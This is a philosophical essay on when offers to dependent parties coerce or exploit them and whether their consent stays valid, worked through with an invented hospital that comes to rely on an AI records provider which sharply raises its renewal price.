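# Coercive offers, exploitation and consent under dependence on AI

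## Consent, offers and dependence

Consent is the act by which one person permits another to do something that would otherwise wrong her. For example, a surgeon's cut is an assault unless the patient has consented to it. Medicine, employment, commerce and sexual relations all rely heavily on consent, and in all of them people often give it to someone they depend on. They may then accept terms they would have refused if they had an alternative. Philosophers disagree about when an offer to such a person coerces her, when it exploits her, and whether her agreement still counts.

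The same difficulty now arises with artificial intelligence. A firm or public body that hands a task to an AI system may lose the staff and skills to do the task itself, which weakens its position in bargaining with the supplier. Some writers on AI safety propose that an AI should ask people's permission before it affects anything that belongs to them. The value of that rule depends on how much permission means when the person giving it can hardly refuse.

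### What consent does

People have rights against one another, such as the right that others not touch their bodies, take their property or read their letters. *Consent in Clinical Research* defines consent as communicating an intention to make it the case that another person would not wrong you by treating you in a certain way. Consent purports to waive a right, and it is valid if it does waive it. So a signature can be genuine and still leave the other party with no more right to act than before.

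Philosophers sometimes speak of the moral "magic" of consent, because a word or a nod can make a wrongful act rightful. Consent is a waiver that covers an act under a particular description. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a man lets a physician touch his testicles as part of a cancer examination. If the physician touched him for some other purpose, it would be without his consent.

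*The Separate Grounds of Competence* (Bromwich and Millum, 2026) lists five conditions that most writers accept as necessary and together sufficient for valid consent: competence, disclosure, understanding, voluntariness, and a token of consent, meaning a word or act that expresses it. Writers often combine disclosure and understanding into one condition, information, and take the token for granted, which leaves competence, information and voluntariness.

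Competence is the standing to make a decision. A toddler has a right against bodily harm but cannot waive it, and may own toys but cannot give them away. For Bromwich and Millum, competence consists of two rights. The first is the power to alter one's claims, for instance by consenting. The second is a claim against others interfering with one's decisions for one's own good. Because of this second right, it is a serious matter to protect a competent adult by setting aside her agreement, even when the agreement looks bad.

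The information condition requires that the person asking for consent disclose the relevant facts and that the person consenting understand them. How much must be disclosed, and how well it must be understood, is disputed. Legal standards have variously required doctors to disclose what the profession customarily tells patients, what a reasonable patient would want to know, or what the particular patient would want to know. In another paper with Millum, Bromwich argues that a person must understand little more than that she is giving consent and how to exercise her right to give or refuse it.

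Voluntariness is the condition of consent that dependence puts in doubt. Roughly, a person consents voluntarily when the choice is her own and nobody has forced it on her. Consent given at gunpoint is plainly not voluntary. But a dependent person may reasonably feel that she could not have said no, even if nobody threatened her or spoke to her harshly.

### Why dependence puts voluntariness in doubt

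A person's fallback is what she can get or do if she refuses a proposal. She depends on a supplier, such as a doctor, an employer, a landlord or a software company, when her fallback would be very bad if that supplier stopped.

Suppose a doctor asks her own patient to join a study she is running. She makes no threat, but the patient worries that his care will suffer if he declines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, medical ethics has normally treated the consent as invalid if the worry is well founded or the doctor has planted it. Even if the doctor has done nothing to cause the worry, many still regard the consent as involuntary, because the patient cannot be sure his care is safe and the doctor has so much more power than he does. The October 2024 version of the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (first adopted in 1964), the main international statement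 of ethics for medical research, requires researchers to be "particularly cautious" with participants who are in a dependent relationship with them. Someone independent of the relationship must ask for the consent instead, and a refusal must never affect the patient's care.

European data protection law applies similar reasoning to employees. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) keeps the application of the EU's privacy regulation, the GDPR, consistent across countries. In *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020), the board reasoned that an employee who depends on her employer is unlikely to be able to refuse a request, such as one for cameras in the workplace, without fear or a real risk of suffering for it. It therefore told employers not to rely on consent for most of the personal data they process at work. The board makes an exception when refusal has no adverse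 consequences at all, even though the employees are still dependent on their employer. For example, a film crew comes to an office, and the employer asks the people who sit there whether they agree to appear in the background. Those who refuse get equivalent desks elsewhere in the building until the filming is over.

The board has since considered a case in which people became dependent on a service by using it. The EDPB's *Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent in the Context of Consent or Pay* (2024) addressed large online platforms that asked users either to consent to advertising based on tracking or to pay a fee. It concluded that in most cases a platform that offers only those two options will not obtain valid consent. Part of the reasoning concerns lock-in. Long-time users have contacts, followers, messages and pictures on a platform and may be unable to take them elsewhere. The board urged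 particular caution about services that built up a large user base while they were free to everyone. People joined expecting not to pay, came to rely on the service more over time, and then had to choose between a fee and their data. The EDPB wrote that this "could be seen as an example of leveraging a clear imbalance against users". To the objection that nobody has to use the platform, it answered that leaving may not be practical for some users. Meta, the owner of Facebook, challenged the opinion, and the EU's General Court dismissed the challenge as partly inadmissible and partly without any foundation in law, according to CADE's *EU Court dismisses Meta’s challenge to EDPB’s ‘consent or pay’ opinion*.

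These rules are for particular fields, and regulators have reason to err on the side of caution. The rules show that people who deal with consent for a living regard dependence as a warning sign, but not that dependence always invalidates consent. A patient who will die without an operation depends on her surgeon about as much as one person can depend on another, yet hardly anyone thinks this makes her unable to consent to the operation.

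### Proposals, reservation prices and surplus

To be more exact about what a dependent person agrees to, it helps to borrow some vocabulary from the study of bargaining.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* explains that threats and offers are both proposals, conditional statements of the form "if you do A, I will do B". A proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than some baseline, and an offer if it would leave them better off. The baseline is a situation chosen for the comparison.

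How attractive a proposal is depends on the fallback, which writers on negotiation call a BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". The Program on Negotiation's *reservation price* describes a method for finding it. The negotiator lists everything she might plausibly do if the talks fail, estimates what each option is worth, and picks the best. She can then work out her reservation price, the point at which she would do better to walk away. For a buyer, this is the most she would pay, and for a seller, the least she would accept. Rowe, in *More Terms in Negotiation*, calls the distance between the buyer's maximum and the seller's minimum the bargaining range. If the seller's minimum is above the buyer's maximum, no price suits both, and they will not trade unless one of them changes their mind.

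A person's fallback in a negotiation, or BATNA, matters even if the talks succeed. Sebenius, in *BATNAs in Negotiation*, counts thinking otherwise as a common mistake, along with asking how to negotiate when one has no BATNA. Everyone has a fallback, because something always happens if the answer is no. A dependent person's fallback is terrible, and this affects the terms she will accept even if she never has to use it.

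The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives the example of a person selling an old television. The owner would accept $50 or more, the buyer would pay up to $100, and they settle on $75. The seller gains $25 because he receives $75 for something worth $50 to him, and the buyer gains $25 because she pays $75 for something worth $100 to her. Their combined gain of $50, measured from both parties' fallbacks, is the surplus.

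In general, if the buyer's reservation price is *v*, the seller's is *c* and the price is *p*, then the buyer gains *v* − *p* and the seller gains *p* − *c*. The total surplus is *v* − *c*, whatever the price. At $95 the surplus from the television would still be $50, with $45 going to the seller and $5 to the buyer. The price determines how the surplus is divided, and how it ought to be divided is a separate question. Economists call one side's share an economic rent, which CORE Econ's *Glossary* defines as the net benefit someone gets from a course of action, minus the net benefit of her next-best alternative.

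The surplus does change when a fallback changes. Suppose a shop down the road starts selling the same model for $80. The buyer will now pay the owner no more than $80, so the surplus from their deal shrinks to $30. If the shop closes, her limit goes back up to $100 and the surplus to $50, although the television is the same. A large surplus therefore doesn't prove that a deal does much good, because it can arise when one party has nowhere else to go.

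### A hospital and its records

The following example is invented, and the sums in it are in thousands of dollars a year.

A hospital keeps its patient records by hand, at a cost of 100. The provider of an AI system offers to do the work for 40. Running the system for this hospital costs the provider 20. The hospital accepts, and for three years everything goes well. Since it no longer needs its records staff, it lets them go. At the end of the third year the contract runs out. Doing without the system for the next year would now cost the hospital 300, because it would have to rebuild its records department from scratch. (The 300 is the cost of its best alternative, taking any rival suppliers into account.) The provider's costs have not changed. It asks 200 for the coming year.

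| | First contract | Renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's cost if it refuses | 100 | 300 |
| Provider's own cost | 20 | 20 |
| Surplus | 80 | 280 |
| Price | 40 | 200 |
| Hospital's gain | 60 | 100 |
| Provider's gain | 20 | 180 |

At the start, the hospital would have refused a price of 200, since it could do the job itself for half that. Now it has good reason to pay. As gains are usually calculated, it even gains more from the renewal than from the first contract, 100 against 60, although it pays five times as much for the same work. The surplus has grown by 200, entirely because the hospital's fallback has become worse.

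It is also not obvious that the hospital would have done better if it had never met the provider. Over the first three years it paid 120 for work that would have cost 300 by hand. If it pays 200 in the fourth year, its total will be 320, against 400 by hand, so it will still be 80 ahead. It falls behind only if it pays 200 again in the fifth year, which brings its total to 520, against 500 by hand.

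The hospital's agreement to the renewal seems to meet at least the first two of the usual conditions for consent. Its managers are competent adults who know the price, what the system does, and what the hospital would lose without it. The provider has not lied or broken a contract. It has said only that it will continue the service for 200 and will otherwise stop, and a company is ordinarily free to stop selling something when a contract ends.

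The remaining question is whether the hospital's consent is voluntary, and the safeguards for patients and employees don't help much with that. Someone independent could put the request to the hospital, as the Helsinki rule requires for research, but the price would still be 200 and the fallback 300. The office workers could refuse the film crew because their employer had equivalent desks for them, but the hospital has no equivalent alternative. The closest case is the platform that was free until its users could no longer easily leave. But the board was applying a law about individuals and their personal data, and the hospital is an organisation that pays in money.

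The dismissed records staff may have complaints of their own, but the hospital and the provider both agreed at every step. What, if anything, is wrong with their dealings? If the hospital's consent to the renewal is invalid, the provider has no right to the 200. If the consent is valid, the provider may still have done wrong by asking so much, or this may simply be what an indispensable service costs.

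## How threats are told apart from offers

The provider proposes to continue the hospital's service for 200 and to stop it otherwise. Most people think threats coerce and offers do not, so it matters which this is. The same words can express either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "your money or your life" is a robbery when it comes from a man in an alley, but a drug company might put the same choice to a patient as a life-saving offer. Whether a proposal is a threat depends on the baseline it is compared with, and philosophers disagree about how to choose that baseline.

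### Nozick's two baselines

The American philosopher Robert Nozick set the terms of the modern debate in his essay *Coercion* (1969). Earlier writers had mostly thought of coercion as rulers using or threatening force. Nozick asked when one person coerces another by making a proposal. In simplified form, his answer is that the coercer wants to stop someone from doing something and credibly tells her that, if she does it, he will bring about a consequence that makes doing it less attractive than not doing it. She then refrains, at least partly to avoid that consequence.

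An ordinary sale nearly fits this description, because a baker who keeps the loaf unless the customer pays also attaches an unwelcome consequence to not paying. Nozick distinguished the baker from the robber by comparing the consequence with the "normal or natural or expected course of events".

Every proposal has a consequence for each answer the recipient might give. It is a threat if the consequence she likes less would leave her worse off than the baseline, and an offer if it would not. A robber's victim likes it less if she keeps her purse and he hurts her. People who keep their purses normally come to no harm, so the robber has made a threat. For a travel agent's customer, the less welcome consequence is keeping his money and getting no holiday. The agent has made an offer, because people who pay nothing normally get no holiday.

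"Expected" can mean predicted, as when we expect rain, or owed, as when we expect good behaviour from people. Both meanings usually lead to the same verdict on whether a proposal is a threat or an offer, but Nozick found cases where they don't.

*Coercive Offers* (Stevens 1988) quotes a case in which a slave owner beats his slave every morning for no reason connected with anything the slave has done. One day he says that he will skip tomorrow's beating only if the slave now performs a certain task. The slave could have predicted the beating anyway, so he loses nothing by refusing, and the proposal is an offer when judged against what he could expect. It is a threat when judged against what morality requires, which is that the owner neither beat him nor own him.

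In another case, a supplier usually sells an addict his drugs for $20, but today he will hand them over only if the addict beats somebody up instead of paying. (This is Nozick's version. In *Coercive Wage Offers*, Zimmerman (1981) adds a disagreeable task to the usual price.) The addict could have expected to get the drugs for $20, so by that baseline the proposal is a threat. But if morality requires the supplier not to sell drugs to anyone, then by a moral baseline the addict would have had no drugs anyway, and the proposal is an offer.

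Nozick thought that both the slave and the addict face threats. When what usually happens differs from what morality requires, he uses whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave prefers what morality requires, and the addict prefers what usually happens.

Let *r*, *e* and *m* be how well off the recipient would be, in his own judgment, if he refused the proposal (*r*), if events went as predicted (*e*), and if people did what morality requires (*m*). Since he prefers the better of the two baselines, *e* and *m*, the proposal is a threat whenever *r* is less than the larger of them. The rule therefore favours classifying proposals as threats, because a proposal must pass both comparisons to avoid being one.

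A variation on the drug case shows that whether a proposal is a threat or an offer can depend on who makes it. The police have arrested the addict's usual supplier, and a stranger who had nothing to do with the arrest promises the addict drugs if he beats someone up. The demand and the craving are the same as before, but the stranger's proposal is an offer because the addict had no reason to expect anything from him.

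Under Nozick's rule, the recipient's preferences matter only when the baselines diverge. The philosopher Michael Gorr thought they should matter in every case. But people can prefer almost anything. Workers would like to be paid for doing nothing, and households would like free electricity. If those wishes set the baseline, an employer who says he will sack idle workers is coercing them, and so is a power company that cuts off customers who don't pay. Nozick's rule avoids this because the recipient chooses only between two baselines that other facts have already fixed.

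### The seller who raises his price

In 1973, Harry Frankfurt identified a simpler difficulty with using a seller's usual behaviour as the baseline. Any seller who raised his price would then be threatening his customers, which seems wrong. Zimmerman observes that if the customer can get a better price from someone else, the new price is merely an unattractive offer.

Frankfurt proposed comparing the proposal with what would happen if the person making it did not intervene at all. By this baseline even the addict's usual drug supplier makes an offer, because the addict would have no drugs if the supplier did nothing. Taken alone, however, this baseline classifies some obvious threats as offers. For example, if a parent tells a child that she will get no pocket money if she keeps misbehaving, this counts as an offer, because she would also get none if the parent did nothing.

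Frankfurt therefore added conditions under which withholding a benefit is a threat. The recipient must depend on the proposer for the benefit, she must need it to avoid becoming seriously worse off or to escape a condition she finds undesirable, and the proposer must exploit this by demanding something unfair or improper in return. A butcher who raises his price threatens a customer only if he takes improper advantage of having her in his power.

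Stevens accepts the condition about dependence, since a customer need not care if one shop refuses her when the next will serve her. He rejects the condition about price. Suppose an employee is embezzling from her firm and could not easily find another job. If her employer says he will dismiss her unless she stops, he is threatening her, even though he is asking nothing unfair. Stevens's own test also awkwardly implies that any price rise by a monopolist is partly a threat and partly an offer, even though he agrees with Frankfurt that the drug supplier has simply made a new and worse offer.

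### Wertheimer's test

In *Coercion* (1987), Alan Wertheimer based his theory largely on how American courts reasoned about contracts, confessions, plea bargains and blackmail. Under his test, a proposal coerces someone only if she has no reasonable choice but to accept and refusing would leave her worse off than she has a right to be in relation to the person making the proposal.

Gauthier, in *Just Bargains*, retells two of Wertheimer's examples. A lifeguard sees a swimmer in distress and asks for a large payment before he will rescue her. She is better off with this proposal than with no lifeguard, but she has a right to expect a lifeguard to rescue her, so he coerces her. A prosecutor tells a defendant to plead guilty to a minor crime or stand trial for a serious one. This may leave the defendant worse off than before, but prosecutors are entitled to bring charges, so the proposal is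 not coercive.

Wertheimer's test also explains why a patient can consent to an operation that she needs to survive. If a surgeon tells a patient with gangrene that she will probably die unless he amputates her leg, she has no reasonable alternative. But he isn't proposing to deprive her of anything she has a right to, so her consent is valid.

Two cases in *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad* (Garnett 2018) are a good argument for including rights in the test. In both, a customer urgently needs medicine that a pharmacist will hand over only for $50. The first pharmacist runs a private business and charges a reasonable price. The second is a public employee whose job is to dispense the medicine free, and the $50 is a bribe. Both customers have the same options, but only the second could fairly demand his money back on the ground that he was coerced into paying. This seems to be because he already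 had a right to the medicine.

### The hospital's 200

We can now apply the baselines to the hospital. If it refuses to pay $200,000 a year, its costs for the year will be $300,000.

| Baseline | Hospital's cost | If it pays 200 | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service at last year's price | 40 | 160 worse | 260 worse |
| No service next year | 300 | 100 better | No different |
| Never having adopted the system | 100 | 100 worse | 200 worse |

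Whether the provider's proposal is a threat or an offer depends on the baseline. It is a threat compared with last year's price or with never having adopted the system, but an offer compared with having no service. All the figures are certain and everyone involved could agree on them, so more accounting won't settle the question.

Nozick's predicted baseline is last year's price if the managers had good reason to expect another year at 40. If the first contract had stated that the price would rise to 200 after three years, the managers could have predicted the increase, and the demand for 200 would not be a threat by this baseline. The hospital would still be just as dependent and would pay just as much. A supplier could thus avoid making threats by announcing its increases early enough, which gives some protection only to customers who read the contract before dismissing their staff.

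The proposal is an offer by Frankfurt's basic comparison, since there would be no service without the provider. But the hospital depends on the provider and badly needs the service, so the verdict depends on whether 200 is an unfair price for something that costs 20 to supply. Under Wertheimer's test, the verdict depends on what the hospital has a right to. Its contract has ended, and if it has no other claim on the provider, the provider has not coerced it. If the hospital did have a right to renew at, say, 60, refusing the proposal would leave it 240 worse off than it should be, and the provider would be in much the same position as the corrupt pharmacist.

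For a customer who regrets becoming dependent, the natural baseline seems to be never having adopted the system. But the hospital is still ahead of that baseline over all four years together, so whether the proposal counts as a threat on this comparison depends on whether the earlier savings count.

### Whether coercion is a moral idea

On Frankfurt's and Wertheimer's accounts, we have to know what is fair, or who has a right to what, before we can say whether the provider coerces the hospital. Zimmerman thinks the order should be reversed.

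Zimmerman discusses the old dispute over whether capitalists coerce workers who must take a bad job or starve. In Nozick's later view, such a worker chooses voluntarily so long as everyone else has acted voluntarily and within their rights. Zimmerman objects that, if this is correct, nobody can tell whether the wage bargain is coercive without first deciding whether capitalist property is just. Once that is decided, he asks, "who would care?" Socialists and their opponents both assumed that they were arguing about freedom and that coercion, if they found it, would be a reason to condemn the system, but on a moral definition a finding of coercion only restates a judgment they have already made about the system.

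He also thinks a moral baseline gives the wrong explanation of why coercion is bad. The slave owner ought not to beat the slave, so he breaks a duty when he makes sparing the slave conditional. But coercion is objectionable because it takes away someone's freedom, which the broken duty doesn't explain. On Zimmerman's own account, whether an offer is coercive depends on whether the person making it has kept the recipient from something better.

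Stevens adds an argument from blackmail. One blackmailer threatens to tell the newspapers about an affair, and another threatens to tell the police about an attempt to pervert the course of justice. Suppose the first ought to keep quiet and the second, as an honest citizen, ought to go to the police. Both are plainly making threats, so the wrongness of the threatened act cannot be what makes a proposal a threat. The argument seems to need an answer from anyone who uses a moral baseline, though Wertheimer's defenders could say that the wrong lies in selling one's silence.

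The worry about circularity is much older than this debate. In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*, the American legal scholar Hale (1923) considered a driver who tells a pedestrian "Pay me a thousand dollars" and promises in return to take care not to run them over. The driver is offering to help by braking, yet most people would call this a threat. Hale thought this was because the driver already has a duty to brake. But people who call pressure coercive because they think it unjustified are reasoning in a circle if they then condemn it for being coercive. Hale concluded that the word "coercion" should carry no moral judgement.

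Hale then applied it to property. The law forbids everyone but the owner to use a thing, and the owner can lift the ban on whatever terms he likes. Someone pays five cents, for example, to be allowed to eat a particular bag of peanuts. A worker takes an unpleasant job for low pay because he must eat, and the law forbids him to take food that others own, to grow his own on their land, or to use their factories except on their terms. In Hale's view, property law coerces him into working for wages. Workers can also put pressure on owners by withholding their labour, and customers can do so by withholding their cash. Hale held that each person's income depends on the relative strength of these powers, and insisted that calling an act coercive does not condemn it.

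By this definition, the provider coerces the hospital both when it asks for 40 in the first contract and when it asks for 200 at the renewal. The hospital also coerces the provider both times, by keeping its money until it gets the service. This use of the word may be consistent, but it doesn't help anyone who suspects that something changed between the two contracts.

Hale has found new admirers, among them progressive legal scholars and conservative critics of the free market such as Sohrab Ahmari. Zwolinski (2026), in *Are markets coercive?*, argues that they want to use his idea both to condemn markets as coercive and to defend regulation on the ground that everything is coercive anyway, and that these purposes are incompatible. His main argument against Hale is that the law also gives people a right to exclude others from their bodies, and enforces that right with prison sentences. If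 excluding people from property coerces them, then someone who refuses to give up a kidney coerces the patient who will die without it. Hale could accept this, since he didn't use the word "coercion" as a criticism. But then, Zwolinski argues, calling markets coercive wouldn't condemn them, because the word would describe everything.

Zwolinski also rejects the common libertarian view that a voluntary exchange cannot be coercive because it violates nobody's rights. Like Zimmerman, he thinks this assumes what it should prove. In his view, whether coercion exists is a matter of fact, and it exists whenever someone uses power backed by institutions to restrict another person's options. How much it matters is a separate moral question with many possible answers. It matters more when the lost options are important, when few alternatives are left, and when the compulsion is direct, as in forced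 labour, where one person is subject to another's arbitrary will. A town with one employer, who pays barely enough to live on and can sack people as he pleases, is bad in all these respects. A labour market with many employers and unemployment insurance is much better, although its workers still have to earn a living.

On this account, the change in the hospital's position does matter. The hospital had a decent alternative at the first contract but not at the renewal, and it can hardly run without the service. The compulsion is fairly indirect both times, since nobody is giving the managers orders. The provider's pressure therefore matters more at the renewal than at the first contract, though less than the employer's pressure in the one-employer town.

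A reader of Zwolinski's newsletter pointed out that no institution backs an ordinary mugger, so Zwolinski's definition seems to leave out the most obvious kind of coercer. A graded scale of coercion is also hard to apply to consent, because the hospital either owes the 200 or it doesn't, and Zwolinski's factors do not show how much coercion cancels the debt. Kiener writes in the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy* that philosophers who define coercion without moral terms often admit that they need a further value judgement to explain when it makes consent invalid.

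Garnett thinks the two sides have been analysing different things under the name "coercion". If someone has coerced you in the first sense, he has acted wrongly, others should not hold you fully responsible for what you did, and nobody should hold you to what you agreed to. Only strong reasons can outweigh any of these. Garnett agrees with Wertheimer that this kind of coercion depends on rights, as the example of the two pharmacists shows.

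Coercion in the second sense is subjection to another person's will, which is bad for the person subjected but need not violate their rights. One of Garnett's examples is a man in extreme poverty who accepts $1,000 for a kidney, far below the market price, from a buyer who did not make him poor. In another, a woman tells a man who is desperately in love with her that she will leave him unless he breaks with his religious community, and he gives in. She has every right to end the relationship, and the buyer owes the poor man no money, yet many people feel that both men are coerced. Garnett proposes that they are right, because being at someone else's mercy makes both men's lives go worse.

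The distinction eases much of the dispute. It answers part of Zimmerman's objection, since coercion in the second sense can count against an arrangement before anyone has settled who has a right to what. But it also makes it harder to show that a dependent person's agreement is void, because only coercion in the first sense bears directly on whether consent is valid, and that kind requires a violated right. The hospital could depend entirely on the provider and still owe the 200. Coercion in the second sense is also hard to apply to the hospital, because a hospital has no life of its own that could go badly. Its staff and patients have lives that might go worse, but the provider never asked for their consent.

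## When the offerer created the need

The hospital could manage without the provider when it signed the first contract, but it hardly can at the renewal. According to Zimmerman, whether an offer coerces depends partly on how such a need arose. On his account, an offer to someone with no good alternative is coercive only if the person making it is also keeping her from something better.

### Two factories on an island

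In his main example, a factory owner kidnaps a man, takes him to the island where the factory stands and leaves him on the beach. The jobs there are much worse than those on the mainland. The next day the owner offers him one, which would keep him from starving. In a second version, the owner of the island's only other factory, where the jobs are just as bad, gets to the beach first and makes the same offer.

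Both proposals are offers, since the man would rather work than starve. If the wages are unfairly low, both owners exploit him. But Zimmerman holds that only the kidnapper coerces him, because only the kidnapper took away his chance of a job on the mainland.

He generalises this into two conditions. First, there must be another situation, feasible at the time, that the recipient would strongly prefer to the one she is in when she gets the offer. The feasibility requirement excludes mere wishes, such as a world in which nobody has to work. Second, the person making the offer must actively prevent her from being in that situation.

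It is surely feasible for a slave owner to free his slaves, even if doing so might ruin him. But it does not seem feasible for an employer to double wages if that would bankrupt him. Zimmerman counts the offerer's losses against feasibility only when he is merely not giving the recipient what she needs, rather than preventing her from getting it. The first condition, feasibility, therefore depends partly on the second, prevention.

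He also requires the pressure to be strong enough. Let *A* be the act demanded, *T* the bad consequence of refusing, and *u* the value of an outcome to the recipient. Someone coerces her into doing *A* only if

*u*(*A* and not-*T*) − *u*(not-*A* and *T*) ≥ *n*,

where *n* is a threshold greater than zero. In words, complying must be considerably better for her than refusing. A robber who threatens to kill his victim easily passes this test, and one who threatens to tie her shoelaces together does not. Zimmerman is unsure about a man who demands $199 and will otherwise throw ink on a $200 blazer. He gives no value for *n* and doubts that anyone could set one precisely.

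The formula gives odd results when the demand is for money. At a price of 200, the hospital is 100 better off paying than refusing, but at 290 it would be only 10 better off, so a provider that charged more would be less likely to reach the threshold. A better measure of the pressure on the hospital might be how much worse refusal has become since the first contract, which is 200 whatever the provider charges.

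### What counts as preventing

Suppose a man throws someone into the water, then offers to save them in return for their life savings. On Zimmerman's account, this is coercion, while a passer-by who finds the same person drowning and asks the same price only exploits them. Zimmerman adds that the promise to the passer-by is probably also void, because the terms are so bad. So even if he is right about coercion, a person who has not been coerced may still owe nothing.

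In an intermediate case, a man who knows that a non-swimmer is going boating removes the life jacket from the boat. The boat happens to capsize, and he offers to rescue the victim in exchange for the victim's life savings. Zimmerman counts this as coercion too, although the man did not put anyone in the water. An offerer can also coerce someone without having started the trouble. A slave owner who enslaved nobody himself still coerces his slave if he stops the slave from escaping.

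Two of Zimmerman's cases involve sellers of penicillin. One quietly buys up the whole supply and charges an infected customer an outrageous price. The other charges the same price after an accident has destroyed everyone else's stock. Zimmerman is inclined to say that the first seller coerces the customer and the second exploits her.

Intentions also seem to matter, at least sometimes. Suppose two prosecutors each charge a defendant with trafficking heroin and then offer to let him plead guilty to possession. One has a strong case and thinks of the deal only later. The other has a weak case and brings the serious charge to scare the defendant into a deal. Zimmerman thinks only the second prosecutor's offer is coercive, but he admits he can't tell whether coercion always requires such an intention. The legal scholar Elhauge makes a related distinction in contract law between contrived threats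 and uncontrived warnings. A threat is contrived if the person making it would not have done what he threatened had he been unable to threaten it.

By these standards the provider probably does not coerce the hospital, because it did not dismiss the records staff or buy up the other suppliers. Its offer would look more like the kidnapper's if it had hired the staff away to stop the hospital from rebuilding, or had kept the hospital's records in a form nobody else could read.

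### Wages, and the trouble with "prevent"

Zimmerman designed his account for the old dispute about capitalist wages. He thinks nearly all wage proposals, even the worst, are genuine offers, and that whether they coerce depends on the period. Many workers in the new mills of the eighteenth century had been better off in their villages. If village life still existed and the capitalist class prevented them from returning to it, their wage bargains were coercive. Later, some workers may for a time have been better off than they would have been under any other arrangement then possible. If so, their bargains were not coercive, at least by comparison with life outside capitalism. If a humane and productive socialism is feasible now, even well-paid workers might be coerced, but Zimmerman does not try to settle whether it is feasible.

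A single employer in a competitive market poses a difficulty for Zimmerman's account, because a worker who turned him down would get the same wage from another. Zimmerman therefore compares the worker's position with a world without any capitalist wage offers, rather than one that lacks only this offer. Employers prevent that world mostly by acting collectively, such as by breaking unions or threatening to move factories to places without them. He also describes a group in Youngstown, Ohio, that tried to buy a steel plant its owner was closing. A study found the plan basically sound, but the group could not raise the capital. Zimmerman leaves open whether the people who controlled the capital had prevented an alternative or had only failed to help.

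Lawrence Alexander argued in a 1983 reply to Zimmerman that Zimmerman's account makes practically every wage offer coercive. Capitalists could give all their capital to the workers, who would certainly prefer that, so by keeping it they prevent the workers from having something better. The account therefore no longer separates good cases from bad.

When workers enter a factory and start using it, the owner calls the police, which looks like preventing them from using it. Zimmerman could answer that keeping one's property is only a way of not giving it to others. But that answer seems to require a view about who is entitled to the factory, and Zimmerman wanted to define coercion without such views.

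An editor of the journal that published Zimmerman's article raised a similar problem with two cases. In the first, a thief takes a car that a woman needs for her living, and offers to return it if she does an unpleasant job for him. In the second, the woman stole the car from the man years ago, and he finds it, takes it back and makes her the same offer. He has removed something she needs in both cases, and the only obvious difference is who had a right to the car. Zimmerman said he was unsure about the second case, and that we may have to give up some intuitions if a theory is otherwise good. This intuition seems hard to give up, since most people would find it strange to say that an owner coerces a thief by taking back his own car and setting terms for lending it out again.

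Other critics think the prevention condition demands too much. Kiener explains that the philosopher Joel Feinberg thought an offer could coerce someone whose only alternative is unacceptable, even if the person making the offer did nothing to cause her situation. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, by contrast, argues that most theories focus too much on the victim's situation and too little on the coercer's power. Adults are naturally stronger than small children, but most coercers have to acquire their power, as a robber does by getting a gun and letting people see it. On this view, how the provider gained power over the hospital is worth investigating even if nobody can say exactly which alternative the provider took away.

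### How far back to go

One of the hospital's three baselines was that it had never adopted the system. When is it fair to go back that far? If we always go back to the time before someone became dependent, every successful inventor counts as a coercer, because people who have reorganised their lives around a better product can seldom return to the old one, and any price rise may leave them worse off than if the new one had never existed. But if we never go back, the man who removed the life-jacket is simply offering a rescue, and people could create a need and then sell the relief from it.

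The answer can reasonably depend on how the need arose. Suppose the provider had secretly ruined the hospital's paper files. The hospital could then fairly insist on being compared with a hospital whose files were intact, because otherwise the provider would profit from its own wrongdoing.

The case is harder to judge if the provider planned it. Suppose it charged 40 for three years so that the hospital would dismiss its staff and have to pay 200 afterwards. Selling cheaply wrongs nobody, and the hospital was free to keep its staff. The life-jacket and weak-prosecution cases suggest that it matters whether someone set out to make another person vulnerable, but a shop does that too when it gives a free trial in the hope that customers will come to rely on the product. Such a plan seems objectionable when it works only because the customer doesn't know about it. There is a good case for going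 back if the managers would have kept their staff had they known what was coming, but not if the provider told them at the start. A plan may be hard to prove in practice, because a firm can raise its price after three years without having planned to.

Now suppose that companies that kept records by hand used to compete for the hospital's business, and they all closed because the AI system was better and cheaper. The provider meant to win customers and did so by serving them well. Here the baseline should still be the present situation. Otherwise, the former customers of every outdated trade would have a claim against whoever replaced it. The case would be different if the provider had bought its competitors to shut them down, which is close to what the penicillin buyer did.

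Most of the hospital's dependence came from its own decision to save money on staff. That is normally a reason not to go back, since one party shouldn't be able to limit what another may charge by giving up its own alternatives. The reason is much weaker if the provider had assured the managers that the price would stay near 40, because they would then have relied partly on that assurance when making their decision.

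A third party can also create the need. A regulator might forbid paper records, for example, or a rival supplier might go bankrupt. The provider is then like the second factory owner, who found the man already on the beach. The hospital may have a complaint against the regulator, but that is no reason to judge the provider's offer against an earlier baseline, though the provider could still be exploiting the hospital.

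These judgements suggest that we should compare an offer with the person's situation before the dependence only when the offerer caused that dependence by wronging or deceiving them. The kidnapper's offer then still counts as coercive, but an honest inventor's does not. However, this rule relies on moral ideas that Zimmerman hoped to do without, and it leaves the penicillin buyer's case unclear, since he may have bought every dose honestly.

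### Hold-up

Economists have studied the same sequence of events, but they want to know how firms can make commitments to one another without being at each other's mercy later.

Oliver Hart, a Nobel laureate in economics, gave UBS the example of a coal mine owner who wants a power plant next to the mine. At first, the owner can choose among many power companies that could build there. Once one of them builds its plant, the owner and that company are largely stuck with each other. Oliver Williamson, who won the Nobel prize in 2009, called this change the "fundamental transformation". In his Nobel lecture, he described his field as the study of how the parties govern their dealings after signing a contract.

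Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, analysed how a firm can exploit a partner that has already invested in dealing with it. A power plant built for one mine is worth more there than anywhere else. The difference is a quasi-rent, and the mine's owner can try to capture it by raising the price of coal once the plant is built. Klein (1988), in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership*, calls this danger "hold-up" and traces it to investments that are specific to one partner.

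The hospital made such an investment when it reorganised its work around the provider's system and let its staff go. This raised the most it would pay for a year's service by 200, and that 200 is exposed to hold-up.

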